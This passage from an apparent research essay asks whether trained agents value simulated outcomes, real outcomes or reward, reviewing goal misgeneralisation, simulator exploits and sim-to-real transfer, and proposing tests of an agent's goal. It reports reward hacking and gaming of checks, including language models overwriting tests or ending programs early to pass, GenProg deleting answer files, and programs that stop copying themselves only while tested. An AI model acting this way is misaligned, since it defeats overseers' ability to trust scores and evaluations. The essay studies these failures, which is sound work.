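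The arm's possible goals are hard to rank by ease of learning. "Blocks in the bin", which covers both simulated and real blocks, is simpler to state than "simulated blocks in the bin" or "real blocks in the bin", because each of those adds a condition that training never tested. This favours the broader goal. A goal about reward seems hard to learn for an arm with one task, since it needs a concept of scoring that the camera images don't supply. It could be easier for an agent with many tasks, as Turner conceded, or for a language model that has already read about rewards and graders. The ranking therefore depends on the range of tasks and what the network has already learned, as well as the length of each goal's description.

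Experiments on colour and shape show how hard it is to predict what a network will learn easily. The agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a follow-up that simplified the maze to try to remove other differences between the two objects. The maze was so small that even an agent moving at random usually reached one of them in time, so reaching an object was weak evidence of pursuing it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Both experiments trained agents from images with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm but got opposite results.

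Brown and Young first trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, including many it had never had to choose between. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that the reward had never required, whereas one might expect erratic choices if training had left the matter wholly undecided.

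Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's other feature less. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, and the most salient features, those the network learns to value fastest, account for the largest share of the increase.

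In a simplified version of the model applied to the block arm, suppose that the fixed level is 8 and that "block-shaped" is three times as salient as "looks simulated". An arm that starts with no preferences ends up valuing the shape at 6 and the simulated look at 2. It therefore values a simulated block at 8 and a real one, which lacks the simulated look, at 6. If earlier training on other images had already given "block-shaped" a value of 6, the later training would add only 2 more, 1.5 to the shape and 0.5 to the simulated look. The arm would still value a simulated block at 8, but it would value a real one at 7.5.

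This illustrates how earlier training could bring the arm's goal closer to one that covers both kinds of block. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a simulated look behaves like a colour. The look might matter less than colour, because everything in a simulator looks simulated and so the look can't help the arm find a block. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent in at most two stages. A variant of their model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

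Language models offer a less controlled example. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises research in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made a model misbehave much more broadly. The training examples didn't specify how the model should act elsewhere, so its earlier training presumably helped determine how the new behaviour spread.

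### Reactive arms and agents that plan

The undecided view is strongest for a system like the arm with four rules. The arm may have no representations of outcomes, in which case its signals represent neither simulated nor real ones. Teleosemantics can't show that it has such representations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that the theory explains what a state represents in a system that already uses representations, but not how a system comes to use them.

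The view is weaker for an agent that predicts several outcomes and chooses among them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and have a separate component that evaluates the targets and can reject bad ones before the agent acts on them. If an arm of this kind represented simulated and real blocks differently, whether it evaluated them alike would be a fact about the arm, even if it never had to choose between them.

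Planning doesn't solve the pointers problem. A planner whose model contains only one kind of block also has no ranking of simulated blocks against real ones. It would first have to learn to distinguish them, and how it learned this could affect which kind it came to value.

A language-model agent that has learned to issue refunds in a simulated shop already knows the difference between real and simulated customers from the text it was trained on, and it can compare helping one with satisfying the other. But it might favour the real customer when the request describes someone in need, and the simulated one when the same choice looks like an exercise. Each response would be a fact about the model, but there might be no single goal that explains both.

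## What exploits of simulator errors show

Simulators contain mistakes, and a mistake can create a separating case that nobody planned. A simulator exploit is behaviour that succeeds only because of an error or simplification in the simulator. It is easy to conclude that an agent using one cares only about its score, but whether that follows depends on what went wrong:

- A *physics error* lets the simulated outcome occur by means that are impossible outside. For example, a block pressed against the side of the bin passes through it and comes to rest inside.
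- A *scoring error* gives reward without the simulated outcome. For example, the code adds a point whenever the gripper taps the rim of the bin.
- A *sensing error* produces only the appearance of the outcome. For example, a block held close to the camera seems to lie in the bin.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four ways a simulated setting can differ from a real one: the agent's observations, its available actions, the results of those actions, and what earns reward. Here, "physics errors" include differences in the available actions, because these also change what an agent can bring about.

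### Errors in hand-written physics

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. A program scored each creature on how well it moved, bred new ones from the best with random changes, and repeated the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Sims selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly. His physics code calculated motion in small steps, and its errors added up when something moved fast, so the twitching gave the creatures "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping, creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

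A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground within one long step before the program detected the collision and pushed them out. These pushes supplied energy that made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. Seekers earned +1 at each step when they could see a hider and −1 when they couldn't, and hiders earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching the boxes or ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts out of boxes, and after another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get in. Ten million games later, the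 hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the playground.

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so a seeker could move the box beneath it by gripping it. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the game.

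Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that were supposed to learn to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. As in hide-and-seek, the outcome that the designers were scoring did occur in the simulation.

### Errors in learned simulators

A simulator can be a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside such a simulator, which they call a dream. The agent's task, taken from the shooting game Doom, was to survive monsters' fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, then trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent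 would die. Finally, they trained a small controller in the dream to choose the agent's actions.

In early trials, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the dream monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to extinguish it. Neither trick works in the actual game. The controller also received the internal state of the network generating the dream, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

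To fix this, they made the dream less predictable. The second network gives probabilities for many possible next images, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the program picks one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the actual game.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 2,086 | 193 |
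| **0.50** | 2,060 | 196 |
| **1.00** | 1,145 | 868 |
| **1.15** | 918 | 1,092 |
| **1.30** | 732 | 753 |

In the game, the controllers with nearly perfect dream scores did no better than random movement, which scored 210. More randomness in the dream made it harder to exploit, but too much kept the controller from learning well.

At a temperature of 0.10, the dream monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Any policy would have survived, so the controller didn't need an exploit and learned nothing useful. A policy can therefore score high in a simulator and low outside it because of the simulator alone. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) finds a related problem in robot tests, where a physics engine may report a contact that the objects' shapes rule out, which can change a policy's score.

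Learned simulators have since become much larger. Ha and Schmidhuber's predicting network had about 1.7 million parameters, while *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video model with about five billion. The paper shows a robot's grasp succeeding in the generated video and failing in reality. It gives two reasons for such mismatches. Each generated image helps to produce the next, so small mistakes grow. Training also changes the policy, so its movements become less like those in the recordings the video model learned from. Reinforcement learning can then reward the policy for reaching situations that the video model gets wrong.

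*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to push a cube into a dustpan, using a learned simulator that predicted both the video and whether each attempt succeeded. After one round, the policy had developed a habit of moving in front of the cube, because the simulator predicted the results of such movements badly. The researchers recorded the policy's attempts, used them to improve the simulator, and trained again from the original policy, which led to more precise movements. Success on the real robot rose from 26.7% before reinforcement learning to 40.0% after the first round and 53.3% after the second. The policy from the first round had therefore improved at the real task while also exploiting the simulator.

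*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a more complete failure. Singh rebuilt a published learned simulator of a four-legged robot and trained walking policies in it. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulator ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. The learned simulator was trained on a recording that contained no falls, so it had no examples of falls to learn from. The policies had also moved into states far from anything in the recording. Singh did not test them on a physical robot.

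Training in a learned simulator can still work well. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recordings, without practising in the game.

Language-model agents can also practise in a simulated world that another language model generates as they act. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a way to do this without access to the real software. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) say in *EnvSimBench* that such simulators produce false information, contradict themselves and fail to track changes, and that these errors corrupt the reward. For example, a simulated shop might confirm a refund that the agent never issued.

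*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a related risk that an agent judged by another language model may learn to hold convincing conversations without reliably making the right changes. LOGIGEN's environments keep their records in an actual database and reward the agent only if the final records are correct.

### Reward without the outcome

GenProg uses evolution to repair other programs. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which it scored each candidate repair by comparing the output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring code then had nothing to compare, so it gave that candidate and all the others a perfect score, although they were still broken.

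Dharna and colleagues describe a similar fault in a Minecraft project at OpenAI. The agent first learned to imitate videos of people playing, and then earned reward for obtaining items. It learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The agent couldn't use the item, but the scoring code counted it as obtained. An agent that got the reward for a crafting table this way couldn't then make a pickaxe, because it had no usable table.

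Another of their cases involves a sensing error. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It was scored as successful 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but it had never left the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, so the game displayed every nearby monster as a randomly changing one. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code recorded a success because it checked only what the game displayed. The simulated claw described earlier, which only appeared to grasp a ball, exploited the same kind of error in human judges.

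Language models exploit scoring errors too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) notes that models trained by reinforcement learning have overwritten the tests for their code, or ended a program early so that it appeared to pass. It also identifies a subtler failure in reasoning tasks, where a model gives an answer that satisfies the checking program but avoids the reasoning the task was meant to require.

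### What the three goals predict

These are the predictions for each kind of error under each of the block arm's three goals, again assuming that an arm with U_world mistakes simulated blocks for real ones.

| Error | U_sim | U_rew | U_world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physics.** A block pressed against the side of the bin passes through it. | Push blocks through the side. | Push blocks through the side. | Push blocks through the side. |
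| **Scoring.** Tapping the rim earns a point. | Put blocks in the bin. | Tap the rim, if that pays more. | Put blocks in the bin. |
| **Sensing.** The score comes from the camera, and a block held near the lens seems to lie in the bin. | Put blocks in the bin, if the arm can tell the difference. | Hold the block near the lens, if that pays more. | Put blocks in the bin, if the arm can tell the difference. |

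The first row follows from the earlier proof that the three goals agree. That proof depends on the scoring code counting correctly, but not on the physics being realistic. Suppose that lifting a block over the side takes 20 steps and pushing it through the side takes 5. In 100 steps the arm can bin 5 blocks by lifting or 20 by pushing, so pushing is better under all three goals.

A physics exploit counts against the claim that the arm does what its designers meant, because they wanted a method that would also work in a workshop. But an arm with any of the three goals might press a real block uselessly against a real bin, either because it was wrong about what bins are like or because it was repeating a habit, so this behavior would not show which goal it has.

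A physics exploit can distinguish the goals if the agent knows enough to find the exploit strange. An arm that knew real bins are solid could infer that it was in a simulation, and if it had U_world, it would then stop counting the blocks toward its goal. Sims's creatures and the hide-and-seek agents had no experience of another world to compare with their own.

It isn't always clear whether an error lies in the simulated events or in how they are recorded. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that evolved ways to stop a landing aircraft with a cable. It produced solutions with a braking force so large that the calculation overflowed and returned zero, which earned a perfect score for putting no stress on the aircraft. One could say that the simulated force was zero, or that it was enormous and the simulator recorded it wrongly.

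Video simulators make it even harder to separate a simulated outcome from the picture of it. An ordinary simulator stores a block's position separately from the picture of the block, so the picture can be wrong. A video simulator has only its generated images and the network's internal state. If the images show a cube in the dustpan, it is hard to say what would make it true that the simulated cube was elsewhere. For an agent trained there, a goal about simulated cubes may come close to being a goal about pictures of cubes. The reward can still differ from the picture. When researchers in the dustpan project checked each against what actually happened, the video was right about success in 88.5% of tests and the reward in 87.25%.

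### Whether the agent had a choice

A scoring error can show whether an agent values reward or the simulated outcome only if the agent could have obtained either one but not both. Suppose the arm can earn 10 points by binning ten blocks or 15 by tapping the rim, with no time for both. An arm with U_rew will tap the rim, while an arm with U_sim will bin the blocks. But if the arm never learned to lift a block, it can't bin any, so U_sim gives it no reason to avoid tapping. If there is time for both, an arm with U_sim loses nothing by tapping the rim after it has filled the bin.

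In many of the recorded cases, the agent could not have succeeded without an exploit, or it is unclear whether it could have. Earlier NetHack agents often failed to reach the Oracle, so the agent that ate the mold may have had no other way to succeed.

A later experiment with Singh's robot gives a clearer example. The learned simulator consisted of several predictors, and the policy received a penalty whenever their predictions differed. This penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode in the simulator at once. Episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. But at the start of this decline, the policy's walking score was 0.017, below the 0.069 that a robot gets for standing still. The policy could not walk, so it had not given up walking for reward.

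The Minecraft agents came closer to having a choice. Agents that had practised imitating the first few minutes of human games, in which people reliably make tables and tools, did not adopt the shortcut. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that can craft and use real items will abandon the shortcut even if it finds it again. U_rew also favours making a usable table, which leads to better tools and more reward later, so abandoning the shortcut would not show that the agent prefers real (though simulated) tables to reward. A test that separates the two goals would need a fake item that brings more reward in the long run than the usable one.

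*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately lets a language model alter the program that evaluates its answers, though nothing in its instructions suggests doing so. On a problem it can solve, the model can therefore earn the reward honestly or by tampering. Even on such a problem, a model that tampers after hundreds of rounds of training may only be repeating what earned reward before.

### Stumbling on an exploit

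An agent may use an exploit without having aimed at it. Training tries many variations, and when one happens to trigger the error, the algorithm strengthens whatever produced that variation. Evolution found the exploits in Sims's simulator even though, as Lehman and colleagues say, it lacks foresight. In the GenProg case, most of the candidates with perfect scores got them only because another candidate had deleted the files, so their scores are not evidence of what they were trying to do.

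Even behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can arise this way. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on self-copying computer programs. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed and then copied themselves faster elsewhere. They did not need to understand that they were being tested, because any mutant that happened to stop copying itself during the test survived.

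The controller in the Doom dream was also very simple, with only 1,088 parameters. It calculated each movement in one step, as a weighted sum of its inputs. It had no procedure of its own for comparing possible futures, so it is unlikely to have chosen its trick because it foresaw a higher score. This is what we would expect from Turner's account of reward, since training only had to strengthen the movements that led to long survival in the dream.

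The timing of some exploits also suggests luck. The hide-and-seek seekers began riding boxes about 270 million games after the hiders started locking the ramps. If the seekers had understood the rules of movement and reasoned about how to get over a wall, they would presumably have needed far fewer games. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports that when language models learn to code, the point at which cheating takes over varies a lot, even between repeated runs, and that how often a model cheats at the start isn't enough to predict it. This variation is weaker evidence for the objection, because a model that was looking for ways to raise its score might also need luck to find one.

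However, how an agent discovered a behaviour doesn't settle what purpose the behaviour now serves. The playground's walls, rooms and objects varied from game to game, so the seekers couldn't ride a box to the fort by repeating one memorised set of movements. They had to fetch the box, take it to a ramp and steer it towards the hiders. By then they were competently pursuing something, but seeing the hiders and earning +1 were the same thing in that game.

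Better evidence would come from an agent that uses an exploit the first time it has the chance, before training has rewarded it for doing so. The block arm could hardly pass such a test because it can learn about a bug only by trying things, whereas a language model could read about one. None of the simulator cases above is a clean example, but the promise-keeping test by Højmark and colleagues comes close. Two copies of o3 with the same history of rewards behaved differently after reading different documents about their grader, and a lucky discovery during reinforcement learning can't explain the difference.

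In those experiments, practice at cheating also made models follow their grader more closely, so an exploit that an agent finds by accident could help give it a goal about reward. Developers may be able to delay the cheating. Deng and colleagues simulated the training process to choose the order of a model's training tasks, and found orders that let it train 96.6% longer without cheating.

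## What transfer from simulators to real robots shows

In sim-to-real transfer, engineers run a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot. Exploits that depend on the simulator's mistakes stop working there, so transfer tests what else the policy learned. Because the robot runs without reward, transfer also looks like a case that could show whether the policy values simulated or real outcomes. Whether a robot arm's success at filling a real bin shows that it valued real blocks all along depends on how engineers get policies to transfer.

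### Training on many simulators at once

No simulator matches a workshop exactly, so engineers train on a whole family of them. In *domain randomisation*, each training episode draws new values for settings such as the blocks' weight, the gripper's friction, and the position of the camera and lights. Write ξ for one set of values and p for the distribution they come from. Training looks for the policy π with the highest

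J(π) = E_{ξ∼p} [ E( r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … | π, ξ ) ]

The inner expectation is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ, and the outer expectation averages this over simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the aim this way.

Suppose a robot using a light grip puts ten blocks in a bin when friction is high and none when it is low. With a firm grip it works more slowly and puts in eight either way. If half the simulators have high friction and half have low, the light grip averages five blocks and the firm grip eight, so training favours the firm grip. An engineer who doesn't know the workshop's friction can still expect about eight blocks.

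Randomisation also changes what the network responds to. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes an image as o(x, e), where x stands for the relevant features, such as a block's position, and e for irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the right answer never depends on e, training on many values of e pushes the network to ignore e.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces one of the first successful transfers from simulation to a small humanoid robot in 2015. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to a network like "just another variation". They trained a network on crude simulated images with random colours and patterns to report where an object was. It located real objects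 to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, and a robot that used it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Off-the-shelf planning software chose the robot's movements, so this result is not evidence about what goals a network might learn.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for a robot arm to push an object to a target in simulators with varied physics. The arm did about as well on a real table.

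### Adapting to the physics at hand

A policy with memory can use the first moments of an episode to identify the physics of its environment, so it can do better than a policy that applies one compromise to every simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They started with one simulated environment and widened the range of settings automatically as the policy improved, until gravity, for example, varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn, and the policy learned to turn them.

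In ten trials on the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy completed half of a full scramble 60% of the time and all of it 20% of the time. When only cameras tracked the cube's faces, the rates fell to 20% and 0%.

In simulation, the policy's first flip of the cube was its slowest, and it eventually became about 1.6 seconds faster. Wiping its memory slowed it down again. Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read the cube's properties from the policy's memory. The probes correctly identified whether the cube was larger than average more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on its mass. They suggest that the memory holds what matters for the task. If so, information about whether a cube is real would be useful to the policy only if real cubes required different movements.

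A simulator's state contains facts that no real sensor measures directly, such as an object's exact position. Engineers can first train an expert policy with reward, or program one, to use this *privileged* information. They then train a second policy to imitate the expert's movements using only data that a real robot would have.

*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) used this method for a robot that takes over a surgeon's retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside. The expert was a program that read the instrument's exact position and orientation. The imitating policy received camera images and depth readings, with everything except the instrument masked out, and the positions of the robot's joints. The policy earned no reward even in training, so U_rew is an unlikely goal for it, but it may have learned only which movements to make.

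### Simulated and real success rates

Recent policies often do nearly as well on hardware as in simulation. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model that can also read images a reward of 1 whenever the simulator registered success. The model, which reasons in words before each movement, then picked up objects and lined up blocks with a real two-armed robot that it had never used in training. *DexSim2Real* (2026) covers object handling with a robot hand, *Zero-HLM* (2026) covers a humanoid that walks and handles objects, and *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) covers a humanoid that crosses difficult ground.

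| Work | Task | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Picking up objects, aligning blocks | 75% | 18 of 30 |
| Wang and colleagues | Grasping a surgeon's retractor | 94% | 90% |
| *DexSim2Real* | Picking up and placing | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| *DexSim2Real* | Stacking | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| *Zero-HLM* | Humanoid handling task | 39% | 35% |
| *Hiking in the Wild* | Climbing stairs | 100% | 10 of 10 |
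| *Hiking in the Wild* | Crossing a deep gap | 100% | 8 of 10 |

A policy can perform worse on real robots than in simulation in ways that its success rate doesn't measure. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that one walking policy completed every task on seven different humanoids, but all seven followed speed commands less accurately than in simulation.

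Policies can also transfer from learned world models. *World4RL* (2025) describes policies that first imitated demonstrations, then improved inside a learned model, and averaged a 93.3% success rate on six real tasks. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes policies that learned from scratch in such a model before running on real robots. On three of four tasks in *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a learned model succeeded more often in reality than policies trained in a hand-written simulator.

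The blocks in a learned model come from recordings of real blocks. If reference depends on causal contact, as Putnam holds, this strengthens the case that the policy's concept of a block refers to real blocks.

Some robots also use a learned model while they work. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the results of its movements as it lines up a wrench with a nut. It succeeded in 74.2% of 31 real trials with the size used in training and in 56.7% of 30 trials with other sizes. These trials show that a robot can do a physical task by comparing imagined outcomes, but they don't show whether it values those outcomes as predictions of real ones.

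### What success says about goals

When a robot trained in a simulator does its task in a workshop, no simulator is running and the robot gets no reward. This is evidence against any goal that would give it a reason to act only when a simulator or reward is present, but only to the extent that the robot can tell they are absent.

Let c be the chance that the arm fills the bin if it tries. Let d be the chance that an arm with U_sim recognises the workshop as real, and so has no reason to touch the blocks. An arm with U_world succeeds with probability c, and an arm with U_sim with probability c × (1 − d). One success therefore multiplies the odds of U_world over U_sim by

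c / [c × (1 − d)] = 1 / (1 − d).

Success multiplies the odds of U_world over U_sim by ten if d is 0.9, and leaves them unchanged if d is 0. The same calculation applies to U_rew if d is the chance that the arm becomes certain that nobody is scoring it.

Domain randomisation works best when the real workshop looks like one more simulator, so the same method that makes transfer succeed also pushes d towards 0. If a block arm trained this way works in the workshop, its success is therefore only weak evidence against U_sim.

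Policies can learn to distinguish simulation from reality when the distinction is useful for the task. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained policies on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block. A probe identified observations as simulated or real with 100% accuracy from a policy's encoding of them, and with 74% to 93% accuracy from the network's last stage before it produced an action. Wei and colleagues also ran experiments with a second simulator in place of the real world. Making the two simulators look identical made the policies perform worse when the physics differed, but better when the physics was the same.

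Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found much the same in three other tasks. Practice in one setting doesn't help in the other if a network represents simulated and real scenes too differently, but a network that represents them identically mixes up movements that suit different physics. The best policies used most of the same features for both settings but kept enough difference to adjust their movements to each.

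These networks represent the distinction between simulated and real blocks, which is one condition for having separate attitudes to them. They use the distinction to decide how to push, but nothing in the experiments shows that they use it to decide which block is worth pushing. They also learned from real demonstrations, so their performance on real blocks doesn't need a goal to explain it.

Success after transfer is weak evidence of which outcomes an agent values, because transfer also works in the opposite direction. *X2Real* (2026) tested a policy that had trained on no simulated data. On one task, it succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, though in different ways. If success on real blocks showed that a simulator-trained arm valued real outcomes, this policy's success in simulation would equally show that it valued simulated ones. A simpler explanation is that both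 respond to features that the simulator and the real world share. Those responses could reflect a goal about blocks of either kind, or just a habit.

### Habits that transfer

The arm with four rules, which represents no outcomes, would transfer too. High scores under changed conditions don't rule out such a habit. Tang and colleagues used another policy, π0.5, as a comparison. It had learned from demonstrations of every task in a simulated benchmark and succeeded in 96.9% of episodes there. Changes mostly to the camera, lighting and background lowered its success rate by only 11.2 percentage points. But when it received an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, its success rate fell to 0.75%, because it tended to carry on with the old task.

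Tang and colleagues' own model fell from 74.4% to 57.4% in the same test. When they swapped the objects' positions, so that the old instruction required new movements, it scored 57.5% and π0.5 scored 20.8%. Their model therefore brought about the outcome the instruction described, using different movements where necessary. Similarly, when the physical Rubik's Cube hand turned the wrong face by accident, it usually turned that face back and then made the right turn.

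This is evidence of a goal in the modest sense, but it doesn't show whether the goal is about real or simulated objects. An instruction to pick up an object doesn't specify which kind, and the robot can only reach one kind at a time.

### What failures reveal

When a policy does well in simulation but badly outside it, engineers can remove or change one feature at a time to find out what it depended on. Without the mask that hid the background, Wang and colleagues' policy still grasped 88% of simulated retractors, but only 22% of real ones. It apparently relied on surroundings that looked different in the real set-up. The full policy often stopped short of an unfamiliar retractor with a thicker handle. Wang and colleagues suspect that it treated a wider shape in the image as a closer one.

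Akkaya and colleagues found an even larger gap in the network that tracked the cube. When it was trained without randomised images, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by an average of 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomised images, the errors were 7° and 8°.

Other failures come from differences between simulated and real physics. In *Hiking in the Wild*, a humanoid trained without the usual penalty for stepping on edges crossed 99.94% of deep gaps in simulation but only 3 of 10 real ones, because footholds that worked in the simulator failed on real ground. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a limit of randomisation. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation walked on uneven and slippery laboratory floors, but all of them fell on rough terrain after researchers deliberately altered the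 robot's hardware.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) includes a task very close to the running example. One policy put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. It did worse in the real episodes mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

None of these robots seems to have stopped pursuing its goal when it encountered real objects. They reached for the right thing and missed, or stepped in the right direction and fell, which suggests mistaken expectations about the world. An arm with U_sim that recognised the workshop would leave the blocks alone. However, success rates can't distinguish mistaken expectations from U_sim. Wang and colleagues stopped a trial if the robot's approach stalled, so they would have counted a robot with no reason to continue as a miss.

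Failures can still rule out some goals. If a robot arm's signal for "block" depends on the table behind the block, changing the table may make the arm reach for something else. A goal built on that signal is not about blocks as such, simulated or real. Asking which kind of block a policy values makes sense only if the policy still reaches for blocks when details like the table change.

### Adding a choice

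An experimenter would have to let the arm choose between real and simulated blocks to learn which it values. Suppose the arm has a switch that connects its camera and gripper to either the workshop or a simulator. Each has four blocks and an empty bin, and the arm has time to fill only one bin. An arm with U_world would choose the workshop, one with U_sim would choose the simulator, and one that valued both kinds of block equally would have no preference.

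The result would mean little unless other conditions were also met. The arm must understand the switch, and training must not have rewarded one setting more than the other. Both bins must be equally easy to fill, or the arm might choose the simulator because real blocks slip. The arm must also expect that nobody will score the result or use it to decide what happens to the arm later. It might also prefer the images it knows best, so the experimenter would have to make the real scene look rendered and the simulated one look like a photograph in half of the trials.

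That last condition removes the arm's usual way of telling real blocks from simulated ones. The experimenter could add a lamp that is lit only when the arm is connected to the workshop, and let the arm learn what the lamp means from tasks in which real and simulated blocks slide differently. But the arm might then learn only that the lamp means more friction. Reading the lamp's state from the network with a probe wouldn't show whether the arm had learned this or a concept of reality.

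A model like Tang and colleagues' has a better chance of passing, because it was trained on text about robots and simulators before it controlled either. The experimenter could give it both set-ups, tell it truthfully which one is real, and ask it to fill a bin without saying which bin. If its choice followed the description when the images were swapped, neither a visual habit nor the physics of the blocks would explain the choice.

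## How to test what a trained agent's goal is about

A choice between two bins can show which kind of block a robot arm prefers, but not how much it cares about either. An experimenter can learn more by changing how confident the agent is that its surroundings are simulated and watching whether it will do damage for a reward.

### Varying the agent's belief

Suppose an arm that understands its situation can press a lever that tips ten blocks out of a full bin. Pressing the lever earns a reward of 2, and leaving it alone earns nothing. The blocks are real if the arm is in a workshop and simulated if it is in a simulator, and the arm isn't sure which it is in. Let

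- p be the arm's credence, or degree of belief, that its surroundings are simulated
- r be the reward it expects from the act
- V be the value of the act's outcome, here −10, or −1 for each lost block
- w_real and w_sim be the weights it gives to real and simulated outcomes, from 0 (no concern) to 1 (full concern).

With probability 1 − p the damage is real and counts for w_real V. With probability p it is simulated and counts for w_sim V. Adding the reward gives the expected utility of pressing the lever:

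U = r + w_real(1 − p)V + w_sim pV

The arm presses the lever if U is above 0.

| What the arm cares about besides reward | U when r = 2 and V = −10 | When it presses the lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Real blocks only** (w_real = 1, w_sim = 0) | 10p − 8 | When p is above 0.8 |
| **Simulated blocks only** (w_real = 0, w_sim = 1) | 2 − 10p | When p is below 0.2 |
| **Neither** (both weights 0) | 2 | Always |
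| **Both equally** (both weights 1) | −8 | Never |

An arm whose behaviour doesn't change with p may therefore care about both kinds of block equally or about neither. These possibilities can be distinguished only by how often it presses the lever. Without that rate, a finding that a model acts the same whether or not it thinks it is in a simulation reveals little about its goal.

The experimenter can also measure weights between 0 and 1, by raising the reward until the arm presses. The arm becomes willing at

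r* = 10[w_real(1 − p) + w_sim p].

If the arm takes a reward of 9.3 when p is 0.1 and 3.7 when p is 0.9, then w_real is 1 and w_sim is 0.3, so it cares about simulated blocks about a third as much as real ones.

An arm that never presses the lever may not want the reward. If it cares only about real blocks and doesn't value the reward, it will refuse at every p below 1, just like an arm that cares about both real and simulated blocks. The experimenter can check for this with a second lever that gives the same reward but tips no blocks. If the arm ignores that lever too, the experimenter needs a different reward.

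### Beliefs and grades that mislead the experimenter

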